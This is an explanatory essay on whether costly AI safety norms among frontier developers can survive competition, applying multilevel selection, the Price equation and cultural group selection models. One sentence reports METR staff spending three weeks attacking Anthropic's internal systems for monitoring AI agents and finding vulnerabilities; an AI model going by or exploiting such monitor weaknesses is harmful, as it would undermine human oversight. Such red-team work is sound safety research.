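# Can safety norms survive competitive selection among AI developers?

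## What are safety norms in AI development, and how could competition select among them?

A safety norm in AI development is a shared expectation among developers that each will take a costly precaution, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The norm need not be written down or required by law. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, staff, capital and computing power. Precautions use up some of these resources, while much of the benefit of preventing an accident or attack goes to people outside the company.

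Biologists and anthropologists have long studied the similar problem of how behaviour that disadvantages the individual but helps the group can survive competition between individuals. Multilevel selection theory splits the total change in a trait into a part that arises within groups and a part that arises between them. In cultural group selection, norms spread because groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups imitate them.

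The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure keeps in place and which need not be written into law. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people's willingness to follow such rules depends on what they expect others to do and on what they think others expect of them. A company that tests its models because its engineers are curious has a private habit rather than a norm, and would go on testing whatever its rivals did. If it tests because every serious developer does, it is following a norm, and it loses part of its reason to test if it comes to believe that its rivals have stopped, even though the danger is unchanged.

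A published commitment may record a norm, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has gone from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A law binds a company whatever its rivals do. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The research organisation RAND studied security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that overseers had set common standards because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. One precaution can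 fall under several of these categories. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes its scaling policy and a separate compliance framework, both of which cover chemical and biological weapons.

### Four precautions and what they cost

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and can let outsiders test it too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get days, not weeks, though arrangements range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. One public leaderboard of AI agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The head of one testing company told Axios, for *The people testing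 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that a single undisclosed software flaw, of the kind a realistic hacking test needs, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Such prices hurt small outside testers but are minor for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, a rate of $40,000 in under a minute. Delay is a bigger burden than these expenses. Longer testing ties up staff and, as Charnock and colleagues note, can interfere with the release schedule, and a rival may release first during the delay.

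Testing achieves little unless a bad result can stop a release, so a second norm is to hold back a model that fails. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes that decision from inside the company, which has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team asks for more tests, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter. Sharma advises boards to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch.

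Under Anthropic's policy, a competitor's carelessness can become a reason to release a model. The case for release may rest on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. If it relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve. A developer can also lose business by refusing a customer. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced an order to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not a failed safety test, but it gives an idea of what a developer risks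 by refusing.

Protecting model weights is different because the developer that does it gets much of the benefit. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models whose weights stay private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and thieves could remove their safeguards. A theft could also wipe out years of technological advantage (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Developers therefore have selfish reasons to protect their weights. The fraction of a precaution's benefit that stays with the group taking it is called retained benefit, and for weight security this fraction is substantial.

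Strong security is still well short of being a norm among AI developers. The think tank IFP argues that companies bear only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. IFP also warns that a developer that invests heavily in security when its competitors do not would be at a disadvantage, and it estimates that data centres able to resist the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, so developers that save money on security have had no such case to learn from.

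Publishing risk findings costs the least money of the four but is perhaps the most awkward. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Rivals, journalists and attackers can all learn from such a report for free. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage and the exposure of design secrets among the risks of giving outsiders deeper access, though they also expect openness to earn trust from governments and customers. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus is weak evidence of a norm, because companies that sell shares must warn investors of material risks anyway.

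### The three ingredients of selection

Selection occurs when a practice becomes more or less common because those who have it grow, survive or attract imitators more or less than others do. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and said that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that such short recipes are important when people apply evolutionary reasoning to new domains such as cultural change; an industry is one such domain.

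AI developers' safety frameworks vary. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025, eleven included measures to secure model weights, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Copying happens inside a company when newcomers learn its procedures, and between companies when staff move or managers imitate what they see elsewhere. For example, a group who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. The frameworks spread partly by imitation, from a single pilot in September 2023 to twelve companies in a little over two years. Imitation doesn't explain all of that growth, because sixteen companies had promised to publish such policies at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024.

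The remaining condition is unequal success, which doesn't require any company to go bankrupt. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the total rises, although neither is short of food. The same holds in a booming market. Suppose two companies start at equal size, and the careful one doubles every year while the hasty one triples. After three years they have grown 8-fold and 27-fold, and the careful company's share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to about 23%, even though it doubled every year. Real growth rates are similar or higher. Anthropic's first-half revenue, for example, rose about fourteenfold between 2025 and 2026. Investors can widen such gaps by giving one company more capital than another. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's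 shares lower because its legal form obliges it to weigh the public benefit against their interests.

Changes in safety norms may have causes other than selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents that compete for business. Its control condition has variation and copying but no rewards, so any drift in behaviour there cannot come from selection. The real industry has no such control. The paper also studies correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. Among companies, a practice can also rise or fall with the company that uses it, for reasons unrelated to the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and the explanations offered include models that users disliked and an impressive release by a rival. If Anthropic lost ground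 for those reasons, its safety practices lost ground too, regardless of their merits. Because there are so few frontier developers, this kind of luck could matter a good deal.

### Selection and deliberate choice

Selection does not require foresight. The agents in the simulated market could not scheme or strategise, but competition still changed their behaviour. Managers do look ahead, and a manager may drop a precaution because they expect to lose if they keep it, before any careful company has shrunk or any careless one has grown. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies this kind of deliberate choice under competitive pressure in human players.

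The boundary is somewhat blurred because copying is also a decision. Whether a change counts as selection depends on the reason for it. If managers abandon a long testing period because a rival that tested less has visibly won more business, the change counts as selection, since unequal success caused it. It does not count if they are acting only on a forecast that less testing would win business.

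Fewer companies end up testing in either case, but the remedies differ. A manager acting on a forecast may change course if credibly assured that rivals will keep testing too. Anthropic's position on pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) is similarly conditional. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Assurances help less when careful companies are already losing customers for other reasons. In that case, someone has to change what customers, investors or courts reward.

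### Three nested levels

Competition among AI developers happens at three nested levels. People and teams compete within a company for promotion, budget and computing time, companies compete within an industry or a country, and countries compete with one another. Lewontin noted that the three principles still work if one replaces "individual" with "population", so selection can in principle act at every level, and may act in a different direction at each. One of his examples is a mutant form of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a single organism, the mutant particles multiply faster than the normal ones, but organisms that carry only mutant particles die.

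In AI development, a shortcut could similarly help a team or company against its immediate rivals but weaken the larger group it belongs to in competition with other groups. A team that skips a round of tests ships sooner, and its leader gets promoted. If enough teams do this, the company releases a product that fails in public and loses customers to a competitor. Likewise, a company that spends little on security may outgrow its domestic rivals, but a country full of such companies loses its technical lead to foreign thieves.

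*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) describes how selection between groups can outweigh selection within them, using a model of people who either let AI replace their own thinking or use it to supplement their thinking. Supplementing is worse for the individual but better for the group. When everyone mixes in one large population, only replacement survives. When people live in groups that compete with each other or copy more successful groups, supplementing can spread, depending on how strong selection is at each level.

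### What can happen to a norm

A norm spreads when more developers adopt it than abandon it, and persists when the two numbers are about equal. It erodes when developers drop the precaution it requires or scale it back. It can also survive in name only, when developers still endorse it but no longer follow it.

Outside testing of models before release may be eroding. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the testing periods that companies have disclosed, and spot-checked the results. Outside experts had roughly two and a half months with OpenAI's GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The decline is not steady, and METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Many companies disclose no figure.

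A norm that survives in name only is harder to detect, because anyone counting published policies would count it as a success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closer to detecting it by grading the frameworks item by item. One company described its evaluations at some length but scored 0% for how often it runs them, because it said only that it "typically" repeats them as a model nears or completes training. These grades measure what a company has promised, and it may well do more, but nobody could show that it had broken such a vague promise.

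Experts disagree about which outcome competition makes likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one respondent expected market forces to push companies into releasing models that they themselves think will probably do outsized harm. Another thought developers would take care to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the backlash after it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also acknowledges that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Others doubt that selection is the right way to think about a few companies whose leaders can foresee the danger. They think a norm's survival depends mostly on what those leaders decide and whether they can trust one another.

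## When does selection between groups outweigh selection within them?

When a precaution puts those who take it at a disadvantage but benefits their group, selection within groups works against it, while selection between groups favors it. Which effect is stronger depends on how unevenly the members who take the precaution are spread among the groups. An equation from evolutionary biology puts the two effects on the same scale.

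### The Price equation

George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in 1970 and soon extended it to populations divided into groups. The members of a group could be organisms, teams in a company or companies in a country. In its two-level form the equation is:

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(W_k, p_k) + E(W_k Δp_k)

Here p_k is the share of careful members in group k, and p̄ is their share in the whole population. W_k is the factor by which group k grows in one round (1.24 means 24% growth), and w̄ is the same factor for the whole population. Δ means "change in", so the left side is the change in the overall share of careful members, multiplied by w̄.

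The first term is selection between groups. Cov is the covariance across groups, which is positive when groups with a larger share of careful members grow faster. In the second term, E is the average over groups, weighted by their starting size. The quantity averaged is the change in the careful share within each group, with more weight given to groups that grow more. This term is selection within groups if members keep their habits and pass them on faithfully.

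Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and so predicts nothing by itself. Critics have likened it to the football advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. A prediction requires a further assumption about how care affects growth.

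### The condition bF > c

Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, start from the simplest assumption. With a baseline of 1, a member's growth factor is:

w = 1 + b p_k − c x

The variable x is 1 for a careful member and 0 for a careless one. Being careful imposes a loss of c on that member alone. The group benefit b is what each member gains if the whole group is careful. If only half the group is careful, every member gains half of b, including the careless ones. Treating all of the benefit as staying inside the group is a strong assumption for AI safety, where much of it goes to outsiders.

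The last quantity is F, the fraction of the total variance in care that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of careful and careless members, and 1 when each group is entirely careful or entirely careless. The total variance, V = p̄(1 − p̄), is the sum of V_B, the variance of p_k between groups, and V_W, the average across groups of the within-group variance p_k(1 − p_k). F is V_B / V.

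Beheim and Bell's *Supplementary Materials* work through the derivation, which takes three steps. First, averaging over its members, group k grows by a factor of 1 + (b − c)p_k, so the covariance between growth and care is (b − c)V_B. Second, everyone inside a group receives the same benefit, but careful members grow by c less, which makes the average within-group term −cV_W. Third, adding the two terms gives:

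w̄Δp̄ = (b − c)V_B − cV_W = bV_B − cV = V(bF − c)

Since V and w̄ are both positive, care spreads when bF > c and declines when bF < c. Beheim and Bell credit this result to a 1975 publication by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. F can't exceed 1, so a precaution can never spread this way if c is greater than b, however much the groups differ.

### A worked example

Take two groups of 100 members, one with 80% careful members and the other with 20%. Let b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. In the first group, careful members grow by a factor of 1 + 0.32 − 0.1 = 1.22 and careless members by 1.32. In the second group, the factors are 0.98 and 1.08. Careless members grow faster in both groups, so the careful share of each group falls. But the first group grows to 124 members and the second only to 106, so the overall share of careful members rises from 50% to about 51%.

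In the second case, b and c are the same but the groups start closer together, at 60% and 40% careful. The first group still outgrows the second, though by much less, and care declines overall.

| | Careful at start | Members after one round | Careful after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, first group | 80% | 124 | 78.7% |
| Case 1, second group | 20% | 106 | 18.5% |
| Case 1, both groups | 50% | 230 | 51.0% |
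| Case 2, first group | 60% | 118 | 58.0% |
| Case 2, second group | 40% | 112 | 37.9% |
| Case 2, both groups | 50% | 230 | 48.2% |

The formula gives the same answers. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. In the first case, each group is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09 and F = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. This makes bF = 0.144, which is more than the cost of 0.1. The between-group term is 0.027 and the within-group term is −0.016. Dividing their sum, 0.011, by the average growth of 1.15 gives a rise of about one percentage point. In the second case, F is only 0.04 and bF is 0.016, far below the cost.

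We can also see why F matters by comparing the groups that careful and careless members belong to. In the first case, the average careful member belongs to a group that is 68% careful, and the average careless member to one that is 32% careful. The difference is 0.36, the same as F. Careful members therefore receive 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 more benefit than careless ones because of the groups they are in. This is more than the 0.1 they lose by being careful, so care spreads.

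Real groups also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to care. Henrich (2004) uses a similar model but adds a random term for everything else that affects success. This luck averages out over many groups, but it may not over only a handful, where a careless group that happens to have a good decade can reverse the result.

### Why mixing destroys the effect

Moving members between groups reduces the variance between groups without changing the total variance. Suppose that in the first case one in twelve members of each group, careful and careless in proportion, swaps places with a member of the other group. The groups end up 75% and 25% careful, F is 0.25, and bF equals c, so care no longer has an advantage. If a third of the members swap, the groups end up 60% and 40% careful, which is the second case. With complete mixing, F is zero and only the cost c remains.

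Random assignment is nearly as bad as complete mixing. Chance makes some groups more careful than others, which gives an F of about 1/n in groups of n members. The condition then becomes b/n > c, where b/n is the share of the benefit that a careful member produces for itself. Under random assignment, therefore, only precautions that leave the member taking them better off can spread, and those would spread without group selection.

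Time can have the same effect as mixing. If the two groups in the first case keep growing without exchanging members, the overall share of careful members rises for eight rounds, to about 55%, and then starts to fall. By then the first group makes up most of the population, so selection between groups has less variation to act on, while careless members keep gaining within that group. Eventually careless members take over both groups. For care to last, something has to keep making the groups different. Splitting can do this, and in human societies so can imitation, conformity and punishment.

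Successful groups also need room to grow. Suppose both groups must shrink back to 100 members at the end of every round. The first group then gains nothing from its faster growth, and the overall careful share in the first case falls to 48.6%. Beheim and Bell acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of local competition. Among companies, the equivalent would be a country whose careful industry becomes more productive but can't win any customers from abroad.

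Even where bF > c holds, natural selection need not make groups good at looking after themselves. Gardner (2015) argues in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that groups will appear designed for their own success only if something, such as the suppression of competition between members, almost abolishes selection within them. In the first case above, care spreads overall, but each group is less careful after one round than before.

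### When the benefit depends on how many take part

The condition also assumes that each careful member adds the same amount regardless of how many others are careful. Some precautions are more useful when others take them too. For example, a shared format for reporting accidents is of little use to a developer if no one else adopts it. Beheim and Bell's supplement adds a bonus d that a careful member earns when it meets another careful one. Care then spreads if F > (c − dp̄) / (b + d(1 − p̄)). With b and c as before, a bonus of 0.05 and half the population careful, the threshold for F drops from 0.25 to about 0.18. It falls further as care becomes more common.

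With a larger bonus, the problem becomes one of coordination, for which the Stag Hunt is a standard model. Two hunters who hunt stag together each get 5. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. If more than 40% of the population hunts stag, each individual does better by hunting stag, and the behavior spreads even when F is zero. Below that share, it spreads only if there is enough group structure. At 20%, for instance, F must exceed 0.25. A safety norm of this kind would be difficult to establish, but once established it could survive a good deal of mixing between groups.

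### Groups that grow and split

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, asked when group selection can spread a costly trait from a single individual. In their model, groups grow, reproduce and die. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, and its offspring joins the same group. Individuals who are doing well are more likely to reproduce. Helpers bear a cost c and produce a benefit b, which the other members of their group share.

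When a group exceeds its maximum size n, one of two things happens. Usually a random member of it dies. Occasionally the group splits in two, and a random group somewhere in the population dies to make room, so that the number of groups, m, stays constant. Selfish members reproduce faster inside each group, but groups of helpers reach the maximum size sooner and so get more chances to split. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours helpers when:

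b/c > 1 + n/m

The same condition can be written as (b − c)m > cn. The left side is the net gain from a group of helpers multiplied by the number of competing groups. The right side is the private cost multiplied by the number of rivals inside a group. Helpers therefore do better in many small groups than in a few large ones. With 100 groups of up to 20 members, the benefit must be more than 1.2 times the cost, but with 20 groups of up to 100 members, it must be more than 6 times the cost.

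These figures assume that selection is weak, which means that helping or being helped only slightly changes an individual's chance of reproducing. In a population of 2,000, the descendants of a newcomer whose behaviour made no difference would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of eventually taking over. Selection "favours" a helper if its chance is higher than that, but the chance may still be tiny. The simple formula also requires both n and m to be large, so it is a poor guide to an industry with five leading companies.

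Splitting must be rare too, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. Between splits, a group has time to become all helpers or all selfish, so both halves are of the same type when it splits. Nearly all variation therefore lies between groups, which is the situation most favourable to helping. Migration between groups reduces this variation, and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q, where λ is the chance that an offspring migrates and q is the chance that a full group splits. One migrant per split raises the required ratio by 1, so in the population of 100 small groups it goes from 1.2 to 2.2.

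Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, tested how much the result depends on this life cycle by building a version in which all adults reproduce at once and die, and groups divide every generation. They found the same condition, but with a different expression for the number of migrants. In both versions, groups compete with groups from anywhere in the population, and neighbours do not compete with each other for the same places. In some models where neighbours do compete that way, the extra competition completely cancels the benefit of helping.

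### Is group selection a separate process?

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process, but Lehmann and colleagues replied that it was kin selection. In kin selection, a costly trait spreads because those who have it help relatives, who tend to have it too. Under Hamilton's rule, this happens when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. Lehmann and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's exact result with the methods of kin selection. Relatedness within the groups is 1 because they become uniform before they split.

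The worked example can be described as either group selection or kin selection. Relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule is a statistical measure of how much more likely those with a trait are to interact with others who have it than those without it are. In the example, that is the gap between 68% and 32%, so r and F are the same number. The group-selection account takes the 0.027 that care gains between groups and subtracts the 0.016 that it loses within them, which gives 0.011. The kin-selection account gives the same result by taking the 0.036 that care gains because careful members receive more help and subtracting the 0.025 that it loses to private costs.

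Many biologists conclude that there was never much to argue about between kin selection and group selection. *Social semantics*, a review by West, Griffin and Gardner, opens with an earlier remark by the biologist Alan Grafen that the difference is "purely didactic". Gardner concluded in 2020 that the decades-long debate had been "largely over nothing". In a follow-up to the review, West and colleagues nevertheless argued that kin selection is the better tool, because its models are easier to solve and to apply to particular species.

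The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson did much to revive group selection with their book *Unto Others* (1998). According to van Veelen's *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), they accept that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent. They deny that this makes group selection unreal. If a process can be described in two ways, neither description shows that the other is false. In a conversation in the *Master Class* on his website, Wilson calls the gene-centred view insightful as long as nobody uses it as an argument against group selection.

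Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, thinks, as others do, that the equations leave the question of causes open. Suppose care helped the members who practised it and had no effect on anyone else. Groups with more careful members would still grow faster, and the between-group term of the Price equation would be positive, although nothing was happening at the level of the group. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, cite Okasha for the view that contextual analysis can represent such cases better. This method separately estimates how a member's success depends on its own behaviour and on the make-up of its group. Gardner objects that this is no longer group selection in the traditional sense, because the method still measures the success of individuals. Okasha's worry seems right for anyone who applies the equation to companies. A careful industry may prosper because care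 benefits each careful company, and then group selection has no sacrifice to explain.

Van Veelen disputes that the equivalence holds in general. On this view, it holds when each contribution makes the same difference regardless of how many others contribute. If cooperation achieves something only when enough others join in, no meaningful definition of costs and benefits makes Hamilton's rule always predict the direction of selection correctly. One can choose values for the benefit b and cost c to fit a known outcome, but then the rule has not predicted it. This could matter for AI safety, because a precaution that only some developers take may do little good if a single careless developer can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

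Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies that model group selection and found 68 that addressed equivalence. Twelve affirmed it without qualification, three rejected it outright, 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but said that the two accounts explain different things, and 39 said that it depends on the case. One person did all the classifying, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the broad pattern is qualified agreement on the mathematics and continuing disagreement about its implications.

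Little of this affects the practical question of whether a costly norm will spread. In the worked example, the careful share rises by the same amount on either account, and the same amount of mixing stops the rise. The condition also doesn't require group members to be related. F measures how strongly careful members cluster together, and the clustering could come from common descent, a shared regulator or a habit of hiring like-minded people. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) writes the two-level Price equation for companies, with separate terms for human staff and AI agents, and chooses it because it requires no assumptions about causes. Van Veelen adds that the dispute over kinship is irrelevant to much of the evidence on cultural groups, such as how people learn from one another and how alike the members of a group are.

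## How does culture let costly norms persist?

A costly norm can last only if groups stay different while their members come and go. Even modest migration evens out genetic differences between large groups. Cultural differences, meaning differences in the habits and beliefs people learn from one another, survive migration better because migrants, and especially their children, usually pick up the local language and manners. The border between the Romance and Germanic languages still lies roughly where the Roman advance ended two thousand years ago, although huge numbers of people have crossed it since. *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) cites this border as evidence that learning can outpace migration.

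### Conformity, imitation and reputation

In this theory, conformity means copying the majority more often than random copying would. Suppose a learner observes four people, three of whom are careful. A learner who copied one of the four at random would become careful 75% of the time, and a conformist would do so more often.

In the simplest model, from a book that Boyd and Richerson published in 1985, each learner observes three people. If two of them are careful, the learner becomes careful with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is the strength of conformity. When D is 0.2, for instance, the probability is 73% and not 67%. If p is the careful share of the group, conformity changes it in each round by:

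D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when more than half the group is careful and negative when less than half is, so conformity preserves whatever behavior is already common, good or bad.

People also imitate those who are doing well, and this usually works against a costly norm, because careless members save the cost. Boyd and colleagues use a rule in which a learner meets one other person and compares payoffs. The learner adopts that person's behaviour with probability ½(1 + βd), where d is the other person's payoff minus the learner's own, and β is how strongly people respond to the difference. If care costs c and nobody enforces it, this rule lowers the careful share by βc p(1 − p) per round. Adding the two effects gives approximately:

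Δp = p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − βc]

Care therefore grows if p is greater than ½ + βc/(2D). With β = 0.5, c = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the threshold is 62.5%. A group that starts above it becomes entirely careful, even though careless members always do better, and a group that starts below it becomes entirely careless. If D is less than βc (0.05 here), the norm dies out however large the careful majority is at the start.

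Conformity makes it harder for a norm to get started, because its followers start as a minority. Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman showed in 2008 that conformity hinders rare altruists when groups dissolve and re-form at random every generation. Boyd and colleagues accept this result but consider the assumption about groups unrealistic. If groups last, one that happens to become mostly careful can stay that way and influence others.

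People can benefit from taking care if it protects their reputation. In a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd, people help those in good standing but refuse to help anyone who failed to contribute to a shared project. Refusing saves them the effort of helping, so nobody gains by leaving this punishment to others. This works only if the group knows who contributed and violators need its help.

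### Several norms can each enforce themselves

When reputation or punishment enforces a norm, people who break it lose more as more people keep it. Boyd and colleagues model this by having a careful member earn s(p − p\*) more than a careless one, where p is the share of the group that is careful, s is the strength of enforcement, and p\* is a tipping point. If s is 0.2 and p\* is 50%, careful members earn 0.08 more than careless ones when 90% of the group is careful, and 0.08 less when only 10% is. Every member also benefits from living in a careful group. A careless group would be better off if everyone became careful, but no member gains by changing alone.

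Boyd and Richerson's central idea, published in 1990, is that competition between groups then selects among these stable states. This removes the main obstacle from the previous section, where care declined inside every group and selection between groups had to outweigh that decline. A self-enforcing norm does not decline inside the groups where it is common, so even a weak advantage for careful groups can spread it, given enough time.

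Whether groups keep different norms depends on how strong learning is compared with mixing. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other, and learners took 2% of their examples from outside their own group. When people responded weakly to payoffs (β = 0.01), the share of variation that lies between groups, F, fell to about 0.2. When they responded strongly (β = 0.5), F settled at about 0.8, because each group corrected the few deviations that came in from outside. F also shrinks as groups get larger if learning is weak, but it stays high even in groups of thousands if learning is strong.

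Lehmann, Feldman and colleagues had concluded from models with weak learning that culture can make altruism harder to evolve. They suggested that large groups might also differ from one another because many people copy the same few prestigious individuals. If each member copies a single teacher with probability t and a random person otherwise, F in a large group is about t². Boyd and colleagues tested this idea with data from a Fijian village of 210 people, where researchers in 2003 asked 146 residents whom they would consult about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. The answers implied only a 4% to 5% chance that two villagers had learned from the same person. Shared teachers are therefore unlikely to explain uniformity among millions of people, though they might matter in a group with one dominant leader.

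Strong enforcement can also preserve harmful norms. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour if it does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the punished. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found something close to this in 2008, in a ten-round game played in 16 societies. Players could contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish one another. In some places they punished generous contributors as well as free riders, and contributions there stayed low. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment in which people mainly punished failures to cooperate, whatever most others were doing, which suggests that such cases are exceptions.

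### The slow route and the fast route

Competition can select among stable norms when groups with worse norms die out. Boyd and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 1,000 people, only one of which started with the beneficial norm. A group entirely without the norm had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year. When a group died out, settlers from one surviving group took over its territory. The norm spread through most of the population in about 500 simulated years.

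In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson looked for real extinction rates in ethnographers' records from New Guinea. As Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out per generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, 18% died out in 25 years. The simulation's rate of 1.5% a year comes to about 31% per generation, near the top of this range, but it applies only to groups that lack the norm. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a beneficial norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

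A calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that a share e of the groups without the norm dies out in each generation, that groups with the norm never die out, and that a copy of a random surviving group replaces each extinct one. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. At the median extinction rate, this factor is 1.2, so the 81-fold rise in the ratio needed to go from 10% of groups to 90% takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. It would take about 300 years at the highest rate and almost 7,000 at the lowest. These figures are optimistic, because the calculation attributes every extinction to the lack of one norm.

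Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of societies, points out a further problem. A Mae Enga clan typically dies out when it loses a war and its members go to live with relatives in other clans. The people and most of their culture survive. Cultural groups in New Guinea therefore die out far less often than clans. Clan extinctions can select among norms that differ from clan to clan, but we can learn little from them about norms that a whole people shares.

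Norms spread faster by copying than by the extinction of groups that lack them. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, model people who imitate successful members of neighbouring groups. If a careful group is visibly better off, some members of neighbouring groups copy it. Once enough members of a neighbouring group have done so to pass the tipping point, local enforcement brings the rest into line. That group then influences its own neighbours, so the norm keeps spreading without any group dying out. Boyd and colleagues note that new practices often take over a society in less than a generation. Copying also lets a group combine good norms that began in different places.

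This works only if each group has few neighbours. If one group in 500 is careful and people take their outside examples from anywhere, only about one outside example in 500 is careful, which is far too few to tip any group. If a group has just two neighbours and one is careful, half of its outside examples are careful. Neighbours also have to see the benefit and trace it to the right cause. They will often fail to do so when a norm prevents a rare disaster, since in most years the careless group looks just as healthy and has saved money.

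People can also move to the better group. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let players choose between a group that could punish free riders and one that could not. Most ended up in the group with punishment. Such migration helps a norm only if newcomers adopt it.

None of these routes explains how the first group acquires the norm. In a small group, chance may be enough to establish it. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where a change in the weather suddenly makes fish the main food. The fishermen, who happen to cooperate closely, gain prestige, and other villagers copy their cooperation along with their fishing. A shared shock can also establish a norm, as when defeat in the Second World War turned Japan away from militarism. Boyd and colleagues add that a few battles could easily have gone the other way, and people would have drawn the opposite lesson.

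### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing violators takes time and risks retaliation. Someone who keeps the norm but never punishes gets the same protection without spending the time or taking the risk, which is called second-order free riding. If everyone does this, punishment disappears, and soon the norm does too.

In 2003 Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson published a model of how punishment could survive anyway. Its members are of three types: violators, cooperators who keep the norm but don't punish, and punishers who do both. Let y be the share of violators in a group and z the share of punishers. Apart from the shared benefit, which is the same for everyone, each type loses the following:

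| Type | Loss |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | c |
| Punisher | c + ky |
| Violator | pz |

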